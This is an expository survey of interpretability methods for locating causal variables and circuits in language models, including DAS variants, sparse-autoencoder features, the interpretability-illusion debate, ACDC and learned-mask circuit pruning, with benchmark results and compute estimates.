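Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds a vector of 4,096 numbers at each layer and token position. For a 15-token prompt, trying every subspace size at every layer and position would take almost 2 million training runs. Trying five sizes takes 2,400. Suppose each run goes once through 1,000 prompt pairs. Each pair needs a patched forward pass and a backward pass, which together take about as much compute as three forward passes. The five-size search then takes the equivalent of about 7.2 million forward passes, 15 times as many as patching the whole residual stream at every layer and position on the same pairs.

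Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, remove the search over sizes. Their method, Boundless DAS, orders the rotated directions and learns a boundary b between those to patch and those to leave alone. For one variable, direction i gets a weight of about

weight = 1 / (1 + e^((i − b)/β))

With b = 300 and β = 10, direction 280 has a weight of 0.88 and direction 320 has a weight of 0.12. Training gradually reduces β, which sharpens the boundary until each direction is either in the subspace or outside it.

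They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts that ask whether a price lies between two bounds. They still had to run a separate training for each position they tested, in seven of the 32 layers. An algorithm that checks the lower bound reached an interchange accuracy of 0.90, and one that checks both bounds reached 0.86. Two alternatives, based on the midpoint of the range or on the range as a single unit, reached 0.70 and 0.72. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the space, or about 200 to 400 directions.

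In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) remove the search over positions instead. They train a second transformer that takes as input a description, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's activations on both prompts. This transformer selects the tokens to patch and constructs a subspace for them. The method works in one layer at a time. They chose a subspace of 128 directions after trying sizes from 32 to 2,048.

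| Method | What it learns | What the analyst repeats | Runs for 32 layers, 15 positions, 5 sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Directions | Layers, positions, sizes | 2,400 |
| Boundless DAS | Directions and size | Layers, positions | 480 |
| HyperDAS | Directions and positions | Layers, sizes | 160 |

HyperDAS uses about 2.4 times as much compute per pass through the training data as a version of DAS at a fixed token. If both need the same number of passes, HyperDAS therefore saves compute when there are three or more positions to try.

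It also did better on RAVEL, which tests whether a patch can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for the fixed-token version. Some of the gain comes from being free to select different tokens in the two prompts. When Sun and colleagues made it treat both prompts alike, the score fell to 76.9, with most of the drop on questions about verbs. In a late layer, it often patched punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data, though nobody had known that the model stored such attributes there. The model may in fact store them there, or the method may have enough freedom to steer the model instead of interpreting it.

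### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that someone trains once on a large sample of a model's activations. It learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Each direction d is called a feature, and its strength f is zero for most features on any given token. The dictionary turns the continuum back into a list. To patch feature i, the analyst adds its change in strength to the corrupted activation:

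patched = a_corrupted + (fᵢ,clean − fᵢ,corrupted) dᵢ

A feature that is zero in both runs can't have an effect, so the analyst can skip it. Gradient scoring works as it does for neurons, by multiplying the feature's change in strength by dᵢ · ∇m. The analyst can reuse one dictionary for many tasks but must train DAS again for each causal variable.

The disadvantage is the error term. If the analyst feeds the reconstructed activation back into the model without it, the output can change even when no feature has been patched. Adding the error back avoids this, but patching features still can't change any information in the error. Suppose the clean and corrupted activations differ by (2.0, 1.0), and the features account for (1.7, 0.6) of that. With a gradient of (1, 3), the estimated effect of the whole change is 5.0, and the features' share is 3.5. The other 1.5, or 30%, comes from the error,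 so a search over features alone would miss it. An analyst should therefore score the error as a separate unit.

### Where a subspace does better

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares several choices of what to patch on the same causal variables. The simplest method patches the whole vector. DAS learns its own directions to patch, another method learns which entries of the vector to patch, and another learns which features to patch in a published sparse autoencoder. The table shows interchange accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

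| Causal variable and model | DAS | Selected entries | Selected features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent, Gemma 2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Position of the right option, Llama 3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the right option, Llama 3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Carrying the one, Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
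| Carrying the one, Gemma 2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

The first row comes from RAVEL. Half of its prompts test the attribute under study, and the rest test another attribute, whose answer should stay the same after patching. Patching the whole vector replaces all the attributes, so it fails on many of the second kind of prompt. Patching only a subspace can change one attribute, such as the continent, without changing another, such as the language.

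The second and third rows use multiple-choice questions. The model may first identify where the right option is in the list and then retrieve its letter. In the best layer, patching the whole vector is enough to transfer the letter, so finer units add nothing. Transferring the position without the letter is harder, and the learned subspace does clearly better.

The last two rows concern two-digit addition. No method worked well, and the results for Gemma are at chance. *MIB* suggests that the models may not have the variable the methods looked for, or may represent it in a way that straight directions can't capture.

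Selected features did no better than selected entries in most tests, although the dictionaries contain far more candidates. Both methods chose their candidates with the same kind of training, so the result is good evidence against assuming that a published dictionary provides better units. DAS had an advantage over both because it could fit its directions to the variable.

On the John and Mary task, the benchmark separates the name signal from the position signal in the four middle heads. It measures the squared error between the model's logit difference and the predicted one. The best assignment of whole heads gave an error of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. Selecting entries did nearly as well for position (2.22) but not for the name (2.35). The gains over whole heads are modest, considering how much training they take.

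### Effects through a dormant pathway

A patch along a learned direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network that copies a number x to its output through three neurons:

neurons = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3

Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 could change the output but is always 0. Only neuron 3 carries the signal from input to output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (0.71, 0.71, 0), a direction that mixes the first two neurons equally, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the intended result, but the patch leaves neuron 3 unchanged. It uses the difference in neuron 1 between the two inputs to change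 neuron 2, which then changes the output.

MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each layer converts the activations of 3,072 neurons into an update of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal at the final token of John and Mary prompts. They searched the neurons of MLP layer 8, which contributes little to the known circuit, and the residual stream after that layer, which carries the signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

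| Part patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP layer, the learned direction loses most of its effect when the part that can't influence the output by itself is removed. Patching the whole layer even strengthens the right answer slightly. In the residual stream, the three main patches have similar effects. No direction there is disconnected from every later unit, so the researchers instead removed the part of the learned direction that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because every earlier update at that position has to pass through it.

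The whole MLP layer might also score low because it contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal and cancel each other, as opposing heads do. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it implausible, since nearly every MLP layer between two communicating units would need such a pair. They also replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a direction's effect is weak evidence that the trained layer contains any.

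### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such pathways exist but reject the word "illusion". They regard the pathways as facts about the model's geometry that a good method should be able to find, and they point out that ordinary patches also change activations in disconnected directions.

They argue that the test would reject even neuron 3 in the copying network. Part of neuron 3's direction is disconnected, because lowering neuron 2 by 1 and raising neuron 3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Without this part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

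This result holds only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Patching the subspace it spans requires rescaling it to length 1, which makes the output 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because only one direction can affect a single output. The toy network therefore can't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves call its labels artificial, since rotating the three neurons can exchange their roles.

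The evidence from GPT-2 is more informative, but the two sides disagree about what counts as success. The learned MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and note that they routinely find much higher accuracies in their own studies. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several units share this task, so a unit that removes nearly half of the logit difference matters, and three like it would change the answer.

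For a search, whether the model uses the direction in an ordinary run matters more than the disagreement over the word. The weak effect of the whole layer and the result with random weights favour Makelov and colleagues on that question. These results don't show that DAS is unsound in general, and DAS did work for the residual-stream direction.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

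Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. In the MLP example, the rest would have an effect of about −8% − 46.7% = −54.7%.

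They also show that cross-entropy training favours such parts, because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. The clearest test is the residual stream after the last layer, at the final position, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect on the answer as changing the entire prompt. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, patching one direction learned by DAS moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole vector. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

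When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of changing the prompt instead, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. Ordinary DAS also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at most locations inside the network, including some where whole-vector patching had no significant effect, so a larger effect is not evidence of a better subspace. By this standard, even the effect of the successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole vector.

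Interchange accuracy can hide the problem. If patching the whole vector already produces the target answer, patching a direction that has three times the effect gets the same score.

### Flexible maps and arbitrary algorithms

DAS can only rotate an activation. An analyst could instead train a non-linear transformation, patch some of the transformed values and convert the result back. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on *MIB*, describes an entry that extends DAS this way.

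Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any neural network to any algorithm. A perfect score is then no evidence of which algorithm the network uses, because a rival algorithm could score just as well. Restricting the search to rotations avoids this problem but assumes that the model stores its variables along straight directions.

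It is unclear how much that assumption causes a search to miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. If a non-linear method succeeded at carrying the one, Sutter and colleagues give a reason to require more evidence than a high score, such as a demonstration that equally flexible methods fail to fit a wrong algorithm.

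### Checking a learned subspace

Testing on held-out prompts shows whether the subspace works beyond its training examples. In Alpaca, Wu and colleagues trained on one price range, where accuracy was 0.94, and got 0.95 on another. Accuracy was 0.83 when unrelated text came before the question or when "True" and "False" replaced "Yes" and "No". But this check can't detect a dormant pathway. The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 small also kept its effect on new names, objects and sentence templates.

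Random controls measure how much the method can achieve without learned structure. Replacing the learned rotation in Alpaca with a random one reduced accuracy from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best locations. When Wu and colleagues also trained Boundless DAS on a model with random weights, it reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%), and fell to 0% on the held-out tests. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could manipulate random networks more successfully as their hidden layers grew, so the control model should be as large as the one under study.

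Comparing the subspace with its containing unit takes very few passes. The analyst patches the subspace, then the whole activation, then everything except the subspace. If the subspace has a much larger effect than the whole, the analyst can remove any disconnected part of the subspace and patch again. Checking how the model uses the direction also helps. Makelov and colleagues showed that the middle heads in GPT-2 small write to the residual-stream direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

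Running these three patches on 100 new pairs takes 300 passes, a tenth of the compute used in the training run of 1,000 pairs described above. A random-model control takes as much compute as that training run, so the analyst can save it for the few subspaces that pass the other tests.

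## Searching several levels in one run

A search that goes from layers to heads to neurons has to drop units at each level before testing the smaller units inside them. Some newer methods avoid this by training an adjustable switch for every layer, head and neuron together. They follow an older algorithm, ACDC, which tests connections one by one at a single level.

### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC to automate patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. The analyst chooses the unit size, such as heads and MLP layers, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

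1. Start with every connection intact.
2. Take the unit nearest the output and overwrite one of its incoming connections with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the reduced model.
4. If the rise is below τ, leave the connection corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the unit's other incoming connections, then move to the next unit back.

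ACDC needs one forward pass per prompt pair to test each connection. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit they form includes all five types of component that those researchers had identified.

The order of the tests can affect the result. Suppose two connections can each carry a signal alone. Removing one hardly changes the predictions, but removing both changes them a lot, so ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and they report one case where the order changed the result.

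The threshold also limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, but not the total. A threshold of 0.01 allows a hundred removals that each add 0.009, which together add 0.9. An analyst who wants a smaller or larger circuit has to run the search again with another threshold.

ACDC's results also depended on the replacement values. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts.

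### Learned masks

A mask is a number m between 0 and 1 that mixes a unit's clean and corrupted activations:

activation = m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted

A unit works normally when its mask m is 1, and the formula is an ordinary patch when m is 0. Because the output changes smoothly with m, one backward pass gives the gradient for every mask. Training adjusts all the masks together, with a penalty for each unit that stays on, and then rounds them to 0 or 1.

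Attribution patching also uses gradients, but it computes them only once, with every unit in its original state. Mask training recomputes them hundreds of times as units switch off, so the gradients can reflect one head taking over from another.

Conmy and colleagues adapted Subnetwork Probing, an early method of this kind, to compare it with ACDC. Edge pruning, a later method, puts masks on connections. Makou and colleagues report that edge pruning found circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many connections as those found by ACDC or attribution patching, at equal faithfulness, and that it scaled to the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. However, it requires changes to the model's architecture and additional memory, according to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025).

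### Masks at every level

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, put masks on units instead of connections, and on units of several sizes at once. GPT-2 small gets the following masks:

| Unit | Masks |
|---|---|
| Attention layers | 12 |
| MLP layers | 12 |
| Heads | 144 |
| Single numbers within heads (64 per head) | 9,216 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 |
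| Entries of the MLP layers' output vectors | 9,216 |

That makes 55,464 masks, one fewer than the number of trained parameters the paper reports. The training objective is

loss = (1 − λ) × (faithfulness loss + task loss) + λ × sparsity loss

The faithfulness loss is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. The task loss is zero if the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by at least a set margin, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The method draws the masks at random during training and learns each one's probability of being above zero. The sparsity loss is the sum of these probabilities. Haider and colleagues rescale this loss within each level, so that 36,864 neurons don't outweigh 12 layers. They set λ between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the task and model.

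After training, a unit stays in the circuit if its mask is more likely than not to be above zero. If a layer's mask is off, the method switches off everything inside the layer. A layer that stays on can still lose most of its neurons.

Training the levels together could help with effects that cancel. In the earlier example, a layer's two important heads have effects of +2.0 and −1.9, so the gradient for the layer's mask is small, but the gradients for the two heads' masks are large. Training might switch off the opposing head, which would make the layer as a whole matter much more. But the sparsity penalty might switch off the layer first, since the objective doesn't prevent it.

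### Size and faithfulness

Haider and colleagues tested three tasks in GPT-2 small: John and Mary, Greater-Than, and a pronoun task in which the model should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The table shows the percentage of units each method removed and how well the remaining circuit worked. Lower KL divergence means a closer match to the full model.

| Task and method | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | MLP neurons removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
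|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary: attribution patching | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.447 | 0% |
| John and Mary: edge pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| John and Mary: masks at every level | 76.4% | 50% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Pronouns: attribution patching | 26.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.148 | 90.3% |
| Pronouns: edge pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| Pronouns: masks at every level | 77.8% | 75% | 91.1% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
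| Greater-Than: attribution patching | 21.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.086 | 97.1% |
| Greater-Than: edge pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| Greater-Than: masks at every level | 93.8% | 50% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

The new method found the smallest set of units on all three tasks, with accuracy close to or above edge pruning's. But its predictions were further from the full model's on every task, and nearly five times as far on the pronoun task. Since the circuits differ in size and faithfulness, the table doesn't show which method would give the smaller circuit at equal faithfulness.

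The neuron column also favours the new method by design. The two comparison methods score connections between heads and whole MLP layers, so they can remove a neuron only by cutting off its entire layer, and neither method did this.

Edge pruning removed more connections on two of the three tasks. If every remaining unit keeps all its connections to the others, the multi-level circuit for the pronoun task has 5.3% of the model's connections, compared with 1.1% for edge pruning. Pruning connections after pruning units lowered this to 1.2%. On Greater-Than, the multi-level circuit had fewer connections even without this extra step, with 0.8% compared with 1.3% for edge pruning.

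Small circuits can also leave out units that matter in the full model. On John and Mary, the method switched off all of attention layer 8, which contains two of the four middle heads, 8.6 and 8.10. It also switched off attention layer 11, which contains the negative name mover 11.10. Haider and colleagues used different sentence templates from Wang and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. Compensation by other heads could explain more of it, and training can lower the task loss by dropping heads that oppose the right answer. A unit's absence from a learned circuit is therefore weak evidence that patching it would have no effect.

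### Removable neurons inside the layers that remain

The circuits also show how much of a coarse unit the task needs. The next table totals the per-layer counts for the MLP layers in each circuit.

| Model and task | MLP layers kept | Neurons in those layers | Neurons kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 6 of 12 | 18,432 | 9,735 | 47% |
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 3 of 12 | 9,216 | 3,291 | 64% |
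| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 6 of 12 | 18,432 | 3,366 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, John and Mary | 23 of 32 | 329,728 | 93,803 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, pronouns | 19 of 32 | 272,384 | 87,728 | 68% |

In four of the five cases, the method could remove most neurons in an MLP layer it kept. In GPT-2 small, it removed only 24% to 39% of the numbers inside the heads it kept, so an analyst who stops at heads includes less unneeded material than one who stops at MLP layers.

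These shares depend on λ, which sets how much accuracy the search trades for a smaller circuit. The reduced circuits are still large. Llama's has 93,803 neurons, too many to inspect one by one, so the result narrows the search without explaining the mechanism.

In GPT-2 XL, the Greater-Than circuit kept all 25 heads in each of four attention layers and none in the other 44. Haider and colleagues take this as a sign that the computation is highly localised. It could also mean that training the layer masks determined which layers to keep, but never distinguished between the heads within them. Patching those 100 heads individually could test this.

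### Running time and memory

| Method | Seconds | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 21 | 72.8 GB |
| Masks at every level | 350 | 6.3 GB |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 | 17.6 GB |

DiscoGP learns masks for connections and individual weights. The memory figure for attribution patching comes from loading the whole dataset as one batch, so smaller batches would reduce it. The low figure for the multi-level method is more informative, because masks on units don't require storing every unit's output. Haider and colleagues could therefore run the method on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU, though they ran no other method on that model for comparison.

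The paper doesn't time ACDC. It gives ACDC's cost as proportional to n² passes for n connections, but the published ACDC algorithm tests each connection only once.

Training ran for 500 rounds over 150 to 200 examples. Each round needs an original run, a corrupted run, a masked run and a backward pass, which together take about as much compute as five forward passes per example. The total is about 2,500 passes per prompt pair, compared with 55,464 for patching every masked unit once and four for attribution patching. Learning masks therefore takes far less compute than a full sweep at the neuron level, but much more than a sweep of only GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

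### Choosing the level in CircuitKIT

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which puts 13 search algorithms behind one interface. The analyst chooses whether to search at node level (heads and MLP layers) or neuron level. Six of the algorithms have been tested on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The evidence for the other seven comes only from GPT-2 on the John and Mary task.

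The computation needed at the finer level depends on the algorithm. In CircuitKIT, ACDC runs only at node level; at neuron level, it would have to test the 623 million connections between GPT-2 small's neurons. Attribution patching needs more arithmetic and memory at neuron level, but no more forward or backward passes. IBCircuit, a mask-learning method, works on neurons by default and trains for 1,000 rounds. It needs no corrupted prompts, which helps when an analyst has only ordinary text.

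The toolkit's recommended default is a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients. Seth and colleagues estimate that a variant with an adaptive path between the two activations takes about twice as much compute for the same number of steps.

### Why the best set is hard to find

Ranking N units takes N patches, but finding the best set of units means choosing among 2ᴺ subsets. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. If the heads interact, scores for single heads don't determine the score of a set.

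A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever at least one hidden unit is active, and each unit is active on its own group of prompts. Finding the smallest circuit that still answers "yes" to every prompt then means finding the fewest units whose groups together cover all the prompts. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so if the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of units.

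This is a worst-case result, and easier goals are still feasible. Checking a proposed circuit takes one pass per prompt. An analyst can also find a circuit that fails if any single unit is removed, by removing an unneeded unit, retesting all the remaining ones, and repeating until none can be removed. For 144 heads this takes at most 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 tests, though a smaller circuit may still exist.

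Greedy searches also have guarantees in special cases such as set cover. There, repeatedly adding the unit that covers the most new prompts gives a circuit at most 1 + ln n times the smallest possible size for n prompts, or 5.6 times for 100 prompts. The guarantee holds only if no unit cancels another's effect, and heads in a language model can cancel each other's effects.

### Scoring sets of heads together

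Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested a greedy search that scores each set of heads as a whole. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The effect they studied is the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

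Each set gets two scores. Removal is the share of the effect that disappears when the set's outputs at the final token become zero. Recovery measures how closely the effect returns when those outputs take their average values from the other count, in both directions. The search averages the two scores and proceeds in stages:

1. For each of the 384 heads, calculate how strongly its output at the final token favours one answer word over the other. Rank the heads by how much this changes between 50 and 150 Bs, and keep 192.
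2. Test each of the 192 alone and keep the best 48.
3. Build a set of up to 12 heads by repeatedly adding the head that most improves the score of the whole set.

This takes 192 + 510 = 702 set evaluations, each over a batch of prompts. A greedy search over all 384 heads would take 4,542, and testing every set of up to 12 heads from the 48 finalists would take about 100 billion.

The initial ranking is a weak point because it is based only on each head's direct effect on the answer. The middle heads in the John and Mary circuit affect the answer indirectly, by changing the queries of later heads, so a similar ranking could discard them before any patching.

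The next table compares the search with simply taking the same number of heads from the top of the initial ranking.

| Order of symbols | Heads | Joint search: removal, recovery | Ranking: removal, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906, 0.974 | 0.920, 0.960 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655, 0.759 | 0.704, 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916, 0.914 | 0.934, 0.831 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866, 0.823 | 0.895, 0.716 |

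Random heads from the same layers removed at most 7% of the effect, so both methods found heads that matter. The joint search improved recovery in every row but did slightly worse on removal. Its advantage averaged over the two scores was at most 0.04, a small gain over a ranking that needs no patching.

This comparison matches the number of heads but not the compute used to find them, and the reported running times leave out the shared selection steps, so Li and colleagues claim no overall saving in compute. They also claim no measured advantage over ACDC or attribution patching. The methods optimise different objectives, so the gain may come from the joint score and not from the greedy search.

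They tested how far the greedy search falls short of the best set by taking two pools of eight heads for each ordering and scoring all 256 subsets of each pool. The greedy choice was never more than 0.043 below the best set of at most the same size, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. But 17% to 31% of the possible additions lowered the score, which violates a condition of the usual guarantee for greedy searches. The small gap found in these pools therefore can't be assumed for a search of all 384 heads.
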